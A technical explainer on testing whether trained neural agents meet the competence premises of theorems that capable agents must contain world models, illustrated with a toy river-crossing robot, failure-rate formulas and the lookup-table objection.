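# Testing whether trained neural agents satisfy robust-competence premises

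## The question and the terms it needs

A neural agent is a computer program that uses a neural network to choose its actions. These programs play video games, steer robots and carry out tasks on computers. The network learns during training, from experience or from text, and programmers usually don't specify how its surroundings work. Artificial intelligence researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent must learn this anyway. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without consulting an internal description of the world. Others doubted that this approach could handle long plans and unfamiliar tasks.

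Some recent theorems bear on the dispute. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent performs close enough to optimally on a wide enough range of goals, then its choices alone are enough to work out how its environment behaves, to within a stated error. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a weaker assumption, about average rather than worst-case performance.

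Both results are conditional. They apply to a trained network only if it is as reliable as the theorem assumes, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. We therefore need to ask both whether a trained network that reliably gets things done must contain a model of its world, and how anyone would check that it is reliable. A theorem's competence premise is the condition it assumes about an agent's behaviour. Its structural prediction is what it concludes about any agent that meets that condition. Richens and colleagues prefer to start from competence rather than from assumptions about an agent's beliefs or rationality, because competence "can be measured". That is right in principle, but explaining how much measurement is involved requires some vocabulary.

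### A courier at a river

As an example, a delivery robot called the courier carries letters across a river. Its environment has two states, near bank and far bank. A state is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what happens next. At each step the courier picks one of two actions, "cross" or "wait". Waiting leaves it where it is. Crossing succeeds with probability 0.7 in either direction, and otherwise the current pushes the courier back to the bank it started from.

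The 0.7 is a transition probability, the chance of a particular next state given the present state and the action. It is written P(s′ | s, a), where s is the present state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The table of all these probabilities is the transition model. For the river it has eight entries (two states, two actions, two possible outcomes), most of which are 0, 1 or one minus another entry. Mathematicians call such an environment a controlled Markov process. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

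In the theorems, "world model" means only an approximation to that table. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" because researchers apply it to learned simulators, video generators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Some papers also use it for a representation of the current state, such as a network's record of where the pieces are on a board. Under the theorems' definition, that network has a world model only if it also captures what each move would lead to.

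A policy is a rule that takes the history of states and actions so far and returns an action. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a stated goal, so the same network can head for the far bank or stay put, depending on what it is asked to do. The theorems rely heavily on this extra input because, as *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) explains, a tester recovers the model by giving the agent different tasks and comparing what it does. An agent that receives no stated goal and must infer its situation from its own experience needs a separate analysis.

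### How far short an agent falls

If the courier's goal is to be on the far bank at the next step, the best achievable success is 0.7. This is the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could attain.

Now suppose one particular agent crosses nine times in ten and dawdles on the tenth. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The failure rate, which the papers write as δ and also call normalised regret, compares the two numbers:

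δ = 1 − (the agent's chance of success) ÷ (the best achievable chance)

For this agent δ = 1 − 0.63/0.7 = 0.1. An optimal agent has δ = 0, and one that never leaves the near bank has δ = 1. A plain success rate of 63 per cent would make the agent look mediocre, even though the river causes most of its failures. δ is a fairer measure, but to compute it the tester has to know the best achievable score, here 0.7. That score is trivial to find for a two-state river but often unknown for a large video game.

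The failure rate also depends on how much a wrong choice lowers the chance of success. Suppose the alternative is no longer waiting but a leaky raft that gets across with probability 0.6. If the agent takes the raft one time in ten, as often as it waited before, its chance of success is 0.69 and its failure rate is only about 0.014. Nayebi's analysis of two-way choices gives the general formula, in which the failure rate δ is the probability of picking the worse option, multiplied by the gap between the two options' chances of success and divided by the better option's chance. The two options must therefore differ by a decent margin for a low failure rate to be good evidence that the agent can tell them apart.

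The wording of a goal also matters. If the courier may attempt the river for ever, the best achievable probability of success is 1 for "be on the far bank eventually", but not for "be on the far bank at the next step". Richens and colleagues prove that any state in the environments they consider can eventually be reached with probability 1. The dawdling agent also succeeds with probability 1, as would an agent that tried to cross only once every hundred steps, so they too get δ = 0. Because the 0.7 doesn't affect the probability of eventual success, success on this goal is no evidence that an agent knows it.

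A goal can also be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. For example, the courier might have to be on the far bank at the next step, back on the near bank at the step after, and so on for n crossings without a miss. The best policy always tries to cross and completes the sequence with probability 0.7^n. The agent that dawdles one time in ten completes it with probability 0.63^n.

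| Crossings in a row (n) | Best achievable chance | Dawdling agent's chance | Failure rate δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.099 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.0098 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0.88 |

The agent is the same in every row, but a lapse that looked minor on one crossing ruins its performance over twenty. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved a similar general result in *World Models in Pieces* for agents that never randomise and look only at the present state. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any limit short of total failure, there is a depth at which its failure rate on some goal exceeds that limit. A claim that an agent is reliable therefore needs numbers, such as a failure rate of at most 0.1 on every goal up to depth 5. The table also shows that even the perfect courier succeeds only about once in 1,250 attempts at depth 20, so a tester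 who simply counts successes will need a very large number of attempts.

The theorems require competence at a wide range of goals because an agent can be perfect at one goal while knowing very little about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculated how much an observer learns about an unknown environment from seeing a policy that is optimal for a single reward. If all transition tables are equally likely beforehand, the observer learns exactly n log m bits, where n is here the number of states and m the number of actions. For a world the size of the river, that is two bits, one for each bank. A courier whose only goal is to spend time on the far bank will cross when it is on the near side and wait when it is on the far side, and it would do the same if crossing worked with probability 0.6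 or 0.9 instead of 0.7. Its behaviour reveals that probability precisely only when it has to weigh crossing against alternatives of many different strengths, and the theorems use a wide range of goals to force those comparisons.

### Worlds that a program draws

An agent that does well on one river may have memorised that river. The usual remedy is procedural generation, in which a program generates the layout, rules or tasks of each new instance, so testers can try the agent on instances it never trained on. *DiscoGen* (2026) gives the standard construction, in which a few configuration variables define each instance and training covers a distribution of instances.

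In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 small video games with generated levels, and trained agents on it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). In one experiment, the agents always played a game's levels in the same order. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, which the paper calls "an illusion of meaningful progress", because when the researchers then shuffled the levels, the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Agents trained on ordinary random levels still overfitted to small training sets, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

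Generated worlds now come in many forms. *Agentick* (2026) offers 37 gridworld tasks, each available as text, pictures or raw numbers, so that language models and reinforcement-learning agents can attempt the same problems. Google DeepMind (2025) placed its game-playing agent SIMA 2 in 3D worlds that its Genie 3 system generates from a single image or a line of text.

Good scores on unfamiliar levels are evidence against memorising, but they are not yet evidence for the competence premise of Richens and colleagues. Their theorem holds the environment fixed and varies the goal, whereas a typical benchmark of generated levels varies the environment and keeps the same goal, such as reaching the coin or dodging the boss. An agent could score well on such a benchmark without ever facing the kind of choice that would reveal a transition probability.

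The tester must also decide which policy a network represents. Many networks output a probability for each action, and the tester can either draw an action at random from those probabilities or always take the most likely one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tried both on the same trained networks and the same unfamiliar levels. In the game Miner, drawing from the network's probabilities scored 5.93 on average. Always taking the most likely action scored 0.60, which is worse than the 1.17 expected from pressing buttons at random. A premise about "the agent" is therefore a premise about one of these policies, and the two can perform very differently.

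### Where the question came from

The theorems developed alongside an older and more ambitious question. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth gave the question its best-known form in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). The hope is to show that if a system steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of outcomes, it very probably has an internal world model and a search process that uses it. Thomas Kwa had already offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a proof.

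Wentworth later added a word missing from Kwa's wording, so that the system must steer the world *robustly*. The comments on the post show why the word matters. One reader proposed a computer programmed to take over other machines through a single security flaw, which would have far-reaching effects without a model of anything. Another replied that this would work only until someone patched the flaw, whereas an agent that could model and plan would look for a new one.

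Alex Altair and a small team tried to make the problem precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). In their sketch, they take a class of environments and a class of policies, run every policy in every environment, and discard the policies that perform badly. They then ask how agent-like the internal structure of the remaining policies is. The environments have to be varied because a policy can do well in a narrow class without a model. In mazes without loops, for example, the rule "keep to the left wall" always finds the way out. A giant look-up table, which lists an action for every possible sequence of observations, is harder to rule out because it can copy the behaviour of any agent. Altair suggests two ways to exclude it: cap the length of a policy's description, or widen the class of environments until the table has too few rows to cover them. He acknowledges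 that this is not yet even a conjecture, since most of its terms still lack definitions.

Dovetail, Altair's research group, thinks either answer would be useful. If the implication holds, observing a system from outside puts a bound on how agentic it is, as Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* points out. If it fails, a system can perform well across many environments without being an agent inside, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

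### What a system does and how it is built

Wentworth required that a solution do more than prove that a system behaves as if it had a model, which "gets no credit", and that it not assume an environment with no hidden state. The theorem of Richens and colleagues meets neither requirement, because it assumes that the agent sees the full state and yields a model that an outsider computes from the agent's choices. Dropping these two requirements is a large part of what made a proof possible.

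An agent's implied model is the transition model that one can compute from its choices alone. A look-up table with the right action for every goal and history would have the same implied model as a network that plans its route, because the two make the same choices. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, but they do not claim that the agent uses it to plan.

Researchers have to examine a network's internals to find out how it is built. A probe is a small model trained to read some fact, such as an object's position, from the network's activations, the numbers inside it as it runs. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. An intervention goes further by changing an activation, an input or the environment to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Even this may not reveal a distinct component that deserves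 the name "world model". Another reader of Wentworth's post described an algorithm that improves its plan against many briefly sampled models. It eventually plans as well as an agent with a proper model, without ever storing one.

### What a test has to establish

Testing one of these theorems on a real network requires showing that the environment fits the theorem's assumptions, that the agent meets the competence premise, and that the network has the predicted structure.

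Richens and colleagues require an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities must stay fixed over time, the agent must see the whole state, and every state must be reachable from every other. The courier's river meets these conditions. It would not if a spring flood strengthened the current, if fog hid which bank the courier was on, or if a waterfall downstream could carry the courier off for good. Irreversible changes like the last one are common outside toy worlds. An agent that works on a computer can delete the only copy of a file or send an email, and no sequence of actions can undo either.

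To show competence, a test must compare the agent's success with the best achievable success on the goals specified in the theorem, at a stated depth. A high average score on a popular benchmark does not establish this.

Finding the structure does not show that the premise held. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, the agent failed completely on at least some goals, so no useful worst-case limit on its failure rate held. The method still recovered the transition model with a low average error.

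## What the theorems require of an agent and predict about it

The theorems differ in what an agent has to be good at, how good it has to be, and what follows if it is. A tester needs the exact conditions, because a network can meet one theorem's premise and fall far short of another's.

### Every goal up to a fixed depth

Richens and colleagues build goals from simple conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A condition can apply to the agent's action as well as the state. A goal can put several conditions in order and can offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the length of its longest alternative.

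An agent meets their premise for a failure rate δ and a depth n if all of the following hold:

- The agent accepts any goal of depth n or less.
- It is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action.
- Its failure rate is at most δ on every one of these goals, from every possible starting state.
- The environment meets the conditions described earlier: it is finite, unchanging and fully visible, and nothing in it is irreversible.

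No tester could check the third condition goal by goal, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes (2026) calculates in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Even for the courier's river, which has two states and two actions, the number of goals of depth 5 has more than 300,000 digits.

The proof uses only a small subset of goals, the diagnostic goals. Each one concerns a single transition and offers two alternatives. In the goal that tests crossing from the near bank, the courier succeeds if it chooses "cross" at the first step and then at most k of its next N attempts to cross from that bank succeed, or if it chooses "wait" at the first step and then more than k succeed. The first action only commits the courier to one alternative. After that, the courier has to keep returning to the near bank and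 trying to cross until it has made N attempts. The goal has depth 2N + 1, because each attempt counts as two sub-goals and the first action as one.

About N such goals are enough for each transition, so 25 attempts require about 200 goals on the river and 50,000 in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. The best achievable chance of success on a diagnostic goal is never below one half, because one of the two outcomes must happen. A tester can therefore estimate the failure rate from a moderate number of runs, which would be much harder if the goal were twenty crossings without a miss. The remaining difficulty is that the courier has no time limit for returning to the bank, but a tester has to stop each run at some point and will then count a slow agent as a failed one.

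### How accurate the implied model must be

If an agent meets this premise, its choices determine an implied model whose error on each transition has a limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the implied model's value for it. At depth 50 the formula gives these limits:

| True probability P | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
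| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.064 |

The right-hand column describes an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success. It must still encode a rough model, because achieving even that tenth on every goal means never choosing an option that is far less likely to succeed than the best one. More depth reduces the error for any δ below 1, but halving the error takes about four times the depth. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, limiting the error to 0.01 requires a depth of more than 5,500.

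The bottom row concerns rare events, such as a one-in-a-hundred chance that a crossing sweeps the courier onto an island. At δ = 0.1 the limit on the error is about 0.02, which is larger than that probability, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned that the island can be reached. With 25 crossings, the diagnostic goals can't distinguish a perfect agent from one that believes the island is unreachable. The most likely number of island landings is zero, so both agents always bet on "at most k". Their bets would first differ at 69 attempts, a depth of 139.

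The full premise is more demanding than this because it covers every goal, not only the diagnostic ones. For example, an agent might have to choose between two goals: landing on the island at the next crossing, or failing to leave the near bank five times in a row. Landing on the island is more likely, with a probability of 0.01 against roughly 0.002, so an agent that thinks the island is unreachable would choose wrongly and have a failure rate of about 0.8. A tester who checks only the diagnostic goals would not observe this failure.

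The limit is much looser than necessary for near-optimal agents. As k rises, an agent switches from betting on "more than k" to betting on "at most k", and the switching point reveals its estimate. A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is within one success of the average. But the general formula uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for distributions of any shape, so it allows for even a perfect agent switching a full standard deviation from the average, which is 2.3 crossings for 25 crossings at P = 0.7.

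In this example, an agent with δ = 0.1 can switch only at 17 or 18, which correspond to estimates of 0.66 and 0.70. Its error is therefore at most 0.04, below the general formula's limit of 0.10. Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper rate for small δ and many attempts, in which one part of the error shrinks like δ/√n and the other like 1/n. At 1,000 crossings, this rate gives a limit of about 0.004, compared with 0.015 from the general formula.

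### Agents with only immediate goals

At depth 1 the general formula divides by zero, so it gives no limit. To check whether this was only a weakness of their proof, Richens and colleagues considered an agent that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". They proved that its choices put no limit on any transition probability.

Such an agent needs to know only which action is best for each set of target states. Any list of best actions would also be correct in a world where all actions have the same effect, because every action would then tie for best. In that world the shared probability of reaching a given state could be anything from 0 to 1, so the list can't rule out any value. When the courier crosses to be on the far bank at the next step, its choice shows only that crossing is no worse than waiting.

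The result means that an agent can pursue immediate goals perfectly without a transition model, though any particular agent may still have one. A tester therefore can't use scores on next-step goals, even perfect ones, to determine whether an agent has such a model.

### Changes to the environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, kept the goal fixed and varied the environment. Their conclusion concerns a causal model, which is a diagram of which variables directly influence which, plus the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. Such a model predicts the effects of intervening to change a variable.

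For example, a clerk might read a river gauge each evening to decide whether conditions are safe for the courier. The river's level determines the reading. If someone jams the gauge at "low", the clerk should ignore it, but if someone opens a sluice and lowers the river, the clerk should keep trusting the gauge. To respond well to both changes, the clerk must treat the level as the cause of the reading, not the reverse. Records of how often low readings accompany low water would not show which causes which.

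Richens and Everitt require the agent to make good decisions under a very large set of changes, which they call local interventions. A local intervention alters one variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, for example by fixing, shifting or reversing it. The agent must cope with such interventions on every environment variable, including those it can't observe, and with every random mixture of them, such as a gauge that jams on three evenings in ten. They measure regret as the utility (a numerical score for the outcome) lost compared with the best policy. Regret isn't a fraction, so their limit on it isn't directly comparable with the failure rate δ.

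If the agent is optimal under all these interventions, its policies determine the exact causal model of everything that influences the utility. A few finely balanced environments are exceptions, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the outcomes but not their average. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the utility it loses, and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

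The agent's policy in this theorem takes a description of the intervention as an extra input, such as a report that a gauge has jammed, so the agent doesn't have to discover what has changed. It must then adapt without further training. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their conclusion stronger. Coping with announced changes is easier than coping with unannounced ones, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. An agent that copes without an announcement also meets the premise, because it can ignore the extra input.

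In practice, a tester would usually have to tell the agent about the change, because the agent is compared with the best policy for the changed environment. A clerk could not match that policy if a jammed gauge looked exactly like a working one. But a network that receives only images from a game has no input through which a tester could describe the change. Adding one and training the network to use it would produce a different agent.

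The theorem also places two conditions on the task. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and the agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine the utility. Classification and forecasting meet the second condition. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't, because the agent's actions change states that determine its utility, as when the courier moves to a new location. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases, but haven't proved this.

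Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs less causal knowledge to cope with new goals than to cope with these interventions. A transition model gives the probability of each combination of river level and gauge reading at the next step. That is enough to plan for any goal, but it does not determine which of the two causes the other.

### Average failure and randomised choices

Nayebi allows randomised choices and limits only the agent's average failure rate, written δ̄, on diagnostic goals in which the tester draws the transition and the threshold k uniformly at random. The environment must meet the same conditions as before, and at least some actions must differ in their effects. If N is again the number of attempts, the average error over all transitions is at most

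t/√N + δ̄/c + a remainder of order 1/N

The constants are c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)], where γ can be any number between 0 and ½. A bet is clear if the better alternative has a chance of at least ½ + γ, and close otherwise. On clear bets, a low failure rate limits how often the agent can choose wrongly. The first term allows for close bets, where the agent's choices give little information. With an average failure rate of 0.05, 1,000 attempts and γ = 0.25, the two main terms are 0.055 and 0.075, which total 0.13.

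Because c is always below 1, this limit never falls below δ̄, no matter how many attempts the goals involve. But the limit for agents with a bounded failure rate on every goal shrinks to zero as depth increases.

Whether an average error of 0.13 is small depends on the number of states. In a world with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so the average entry in the transition table is 0.05, and a table of zeros would have an average error of 0.05. An agent could do quite well on the diagnostic goals by always betting on "at most k", since most transitions are rare or impossible. With many attempts per goal, its average failure rate would be about 0.05 without it knowing which transitions were likely. So in a large world, an average failure rate of 5 per cent is no evidence that the agent has a model, and a tester should always report the score of this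 constant bet alongside the agent's.

Cifuentes also allows random choices but keeps the limit on every goal. The failure rate must now be below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin on each diagnostic goal succeeds half the time and so never has a failure rate above ½. The limit on the error becomes

√[ 2P(1 − P)L ÷ N ] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 attempts this gives 0.19, compared with 0.11 for a deterministic agent at the same depth.

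A further result from Cifuentes reduces the set of goals. A diagnostic goal with 25 attempts is simple to state in words, but it has about 33 million alternatives when written out as separate sequences of successes and failures. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below ½, goals with only two sequences are enough, such as "succeed r times in a row or fail s times in a row". The error then shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than in the general formula. But long runs of successes or failures are very unlikely even for the best agent, so measuring the failure rate directly takes many more trials.

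All of these results concern the effects of actions. They don't establish what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently, such as whether a courier pushed back by the current would have got across if it had used a raft. Nayebi shows that even a perfect transition model is generally not enough to answer such questions.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

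Suppose fog hides which bank the courier is on. For this case, Nayebi replaces goals about states with bets about observations. Each test pairs a planned sequence of actions with an event that may follow, such as "cross twice, then hear the mill". The agent first bets for or against the event through a separate output that doesn't affect the environment, and then the planned actions take place.

An agent with a low average failure rate over many histories and tests usually picks the right side of clear bets. If the average is 0.05 and half of the bets have a side with at least a 75 per cent chance of winning, the agent picks the wrong side of those bets at most 15 per cent of the time. Nayebi excludes agents that always give the same answer by requiring that "yes" be clearly right on some fixed share of the bets and "no" on another.

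These bets don't reveal probabilities, since an optimal agent bets "yes" whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bet after a certain history is the same for every test, although the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, a tester has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. With K evenly spaced lotteries for each test, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average failure rate. Ten lotteries and an average failure rate of 0.01 give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.15. Next-step goals alone are uninformative, but adding lotteries with known odds makes even a single-step test informative.

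Partial observation adds a prediction about memory. Two histories can end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must bet the same way after both, and so do badly after at least one. If 30 per cent of the evaluation consists of histories the agent confuses in this way, and the better bet has a 75 per cent chance of winning, the average failure rate is at least 0.1. An agent with a lower failure rate must remember some of what distinguishes those histories.

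Cifuentes reaches a seemingly stronger conclusion, that the error limit for randomising agents is unchanged under partial observation, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals still refer to the true states. After placing its bet, the courier can wander at random in the fog and will eventually make all its attempts from the near bank. It never needs to know where it is or whether it has succeeded, but it does need to know how often crossings succeed in order to place the bet well.

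The result fails if the goals refer to observations instead of hidden states, because an agent for which everything looks alike can then be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. A tester would therefore need an agent that accepts goals about things it can't see, and access to the hidden state to score each run. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for delay might also make the result fail, since wandering would no longer be the best plan.

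### Imperfect agents and unlimited depth

Lu and colleagues prove that an imperfect agent exceeds any failure limit short of total failure once goals are deep enough. They start from a goal on which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best achievable by a fraction γ, then construct a deeper goal that requires it to achieve the original m times, returning to the starting state each time. If the agent does equally badly every time, its chance of success relative to the best agent's falls to (1 − γ)^m.

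They summarise this as "General agents are not universal", but the proof covers only deterministic policies that ignore the history. Such policies handle ordered sub-goals badly anyway, because they can't keep track of what they have already done. For example, one diagnostic bet requires a courier on the near bank to wait once and then start crossing. A courier that ignores its history will either cross immediately or wait for ever.

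An imperfect agent with a memory can keep the same failure rate at every depth. For example, a courier that gives up at the start of one run in ten and otherwise acts perfectly has a failure rate of 0.1 on every goal, however deep. The proposition doesn't exclude this courier, because the courier randomises and remembers whether it has given up.

The proposition also does not prevent an agent from meeting the premise at a fixed depth, which is all that Richens and colleagues need. If γ is 0.001, it takes 106 repetitions to push the failure rate above 0.1, so the agent could stay within a limit of 0.1 at a useful depth even though it would exceed that limit at a much greater one.

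Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time, since an agent may know the important parts of its world and little else. For a deterministic agent with δ below ½ on a set of goals about one transition, the error on that transition is at most

1 ÷ [2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) ÷ (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 attempts, the limit is about 0.06. More attempts reduce only the first term, so the limit never falls below 0.03 in this case. The procedure needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether an agent qualifies, so it suits a simulator better than an unknown environment. It examines only the agent's first choices, so a tester would have to check separately that the agent can carry out the alternative it chose.

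An agent that doesn't satisfy the premise may still make choices that would be sensible in a different world. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent exceeds the failure limit on every goal in a set, one can construct a false transition model under which it would meet the limit. Similarly, if Richens and colleagues assume that an agent is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs about the environment, their proof recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. This version of the proof assumes that the agent has a world model, so it can't show that competence requires one.

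### Premises, predictions and measurements

| Result | Premise | Prediction | What a tester has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, main theorem | Deterministic agent that sees the whole state; failure rate at most δ on every goal up to depth n | Implied model with limited error on every transition | The worst failure rate on the diagnostic goals for every transition, which requires the best achievable chance on each |
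| Richens and colleagues, immediate goals | Optimal on every next-step goal | No transition model needed | Success on deeper goals, because next-step success is not evidence |
| Richens and Everitt | Small loss of utility under all mixtures of local interventions, with each change announced; decisions don't affect the relevant environment | Approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility | Utility lost against the best policy under interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones |
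| Nayebi, full observation | Low average failure rate on diagnostic goals; random choices allowed | Transition model that is accurate on average | The agent's first-step action probabilities, its average failure rate, and the score of a constant bet |
| Nayebi, partial observation | Low average failure rate on bets about future observations | Right side of most clear bets; memory of histories that call for opposite bets | Bets after many different histories, the true odds of each bet, and the share of bets that are clear; known lotteries to recover probabilities |
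| Cifuentes | Failure rate below ½ on every goal up to depth 2N + 1; random choices and partial observation allowed; goals refer to true states | Implied model of the true states, with a looser limit | The worst failure rate on the diagnostic goals, with access to the hidden state |
| Lu and colleagues, one transition | Deterministic agent; failure rate below ½ on goals about that transition | Accurate value for that transition only | The true transition probability, the agent's first choices, and whether it carries them out |
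| Lu and colleagues, unlimited depth | Imperfect deterministic agent that ignores its history | Breaks any failure limit short of total failure at some depth | Whether the agent uses its history, and how its failure rate changes with depth |

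## What would count as agreement or contradiction

No experiment can refute a proved theorem. If an agent seems to meet every condition Richens and colleagues set, but its implied model is wrong by more than their formula allows, the tester must have made a mistake in measuring the failure rate, checking the environment or computing the model.

Experiments can show whether a particular system meets the conditions. They can also provide evidence about a stronger claim that the theorems don't prove, which is that a competent agent contains a model as a distinct part that it uses to choose actions. Wentworth wanted to establish something close to this claim. The title *General agents contain world models* can also be read as making it.

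### Competence and internal models

Suppose a researcher measures an agent's competence and then searches its network for a model of the environment's transitions. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Internal model found | No internal model found |
|---|---|---|
| **Premise met** | Fits the theorem and supports the stronger claim | Fits the theorem, but counts against the stronger claim if the search was thorough |
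| **Premise not met** | Shows that an agent can have a model without being this competent | Shows nothing about the theorem |

The top-left outcome supports the stronger claim only if the designers didn't build the model in. Some game-playing programs are designed with a separate module that predicts the results of moves, so finding a model in them doesn't support the claim.

In the top-right case, the theorem still guarantees an accurate implied model, so the policy must contain that information in some form. Richens and colleagues infer that the network's activations must encode a model too, since the policy is a function of them. But when the courier bets on whether more than 12 of its next 25 crossings will succeed, its activations need only contain the answer to that bet. The probability of 0.7 comes from the pattern of answers to many bets, and the network need not represent that pattern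 while answering any one of them. A researcher who examines activations on a single goal could therefore miss the model.

Neither outcome in the bottom row contradicts or confirms the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for a model but not a necessary one. Under the theorem, an incompetent agent may have a model (bottom left) or lack one (bottom right). A researcher could compare many agents to see whether competence and internal models tend to go together, but that would be a separate empirical finding. If a study never compares its agent with the best achievable score, its results belong in neither row.

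### The lookup-table objection

A lookup table is the clearest example of an agent that could meet the premise without an internal model. In the bets on 25 attempts to cross from the near bank, a perfect courier chooses "more than k" for every threshold from 0 to 17 and "at most k" from 18 to 24. A programmer could store these as 25 separate answers and add simple rules for returning to the bank and trying again. The program would neither contain the number 0.7 nor estimate it, though an outsider could estimate it by counting the 18 "more than" answers.

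Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the similar example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves. They don't think it helpful to say that this program has a model of the game. The theorems' definition depends only on what the policy determines, so the courier's table encodes a world model in the theorems' sense but not in Li and colleagues' sense.

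Although a large enough table can reproduce any finite set of answers, *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* shows that a tester who knows the program's size can sometimes exclude one. If a table has T entries, counting both inputs and outputs, and a particular entry i appears nᵢ times, then even the most efficient code needs at least

Σ nᵢ log₂(T/nᵢ) bits

For a million different bets with two equally common answers, this comes to about 23 million bits, or 2.9 megabytes. A smaller program that gets them all right can't be a table of this kind. A tester would need about 6.3 million correct bets to rule out such a table in a network with ten million 16-bit weights.

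The calculation assumes that the table stores the questions as well as the answers. As one reader of the post pointed out, a program could instead compute where in the table to look. If it can number the bets in order, it needs only one bit per answer, and the same network would have room for 160 million answers. Size is therefore weak evidence against a table when an agent has only two possible answers.

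In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair proposes limiting the length of a policy's description. He suggests that if a short policy does as well as a long table, the way it compresses the table is its structure. In the courier's case, the 25 answers switch only once, so a program can replace them with the switching point.

In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the diagnostic bets with 25 attempts require 50,000 one-bit answers, while the 2,000 switching points take only about 9,400 bits. With 1,000 attempts per transition, the switching points are about a hundred times shorter than the answers. A list of them is effectively a transition model, since dividing each by the number of attempts estimates that transition's probability. A tight enough limit on size would therefore favour programs that store something like a model. But large networks often have far more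 capacity than such a list needs, and even a program that stores the list doesn't have to use it for planning.

### What a wrong implied model shows

Rearranging the formula for the error limit gives a test of the competence premise. If the implied model is wrong by ε on a transition with true probability P, then the agent's failure rate on some diagnostic goal of depth n or less must satisfy

δ ≥ 1 − 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)ε²)

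With P = 0.5, n = 50 and ε = 0.3, δ is at least about 0.89. For example, suppose the courier is on a river where crossings succeed half the time. If it has 25 attempts but doesn't switch to "at most k" until k = 20, its implied probability is 20/25 = 0.8. It must have bet on "more than 19" when k was 19. That bet wins about once in 490 tries, so its failure rate on this goal is in fact at least 0.998. The exact binomial probabilities give a stricter test than the formula:

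| Threshold at which the agent switches | Implied probability | Error ε | Lowest possible δ from the formula | Lowest possible δ from exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 18 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

A tester can therefore show that an agent fails the premise from the true probability and the agent's first choices, without running any goal to the end. Correct first choices alone, however, don't establish competence.

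The calculation relies on the theorem's assumptions about the environment. If each crossing wears down the courier's motor without changing anything the courier can observe, later crossings will succeed less often. A good agent would allow for this in its bets. A tester who measured the crossing probability only with a fresh motor would wrongly conclude that the agent's model was inaccurate.

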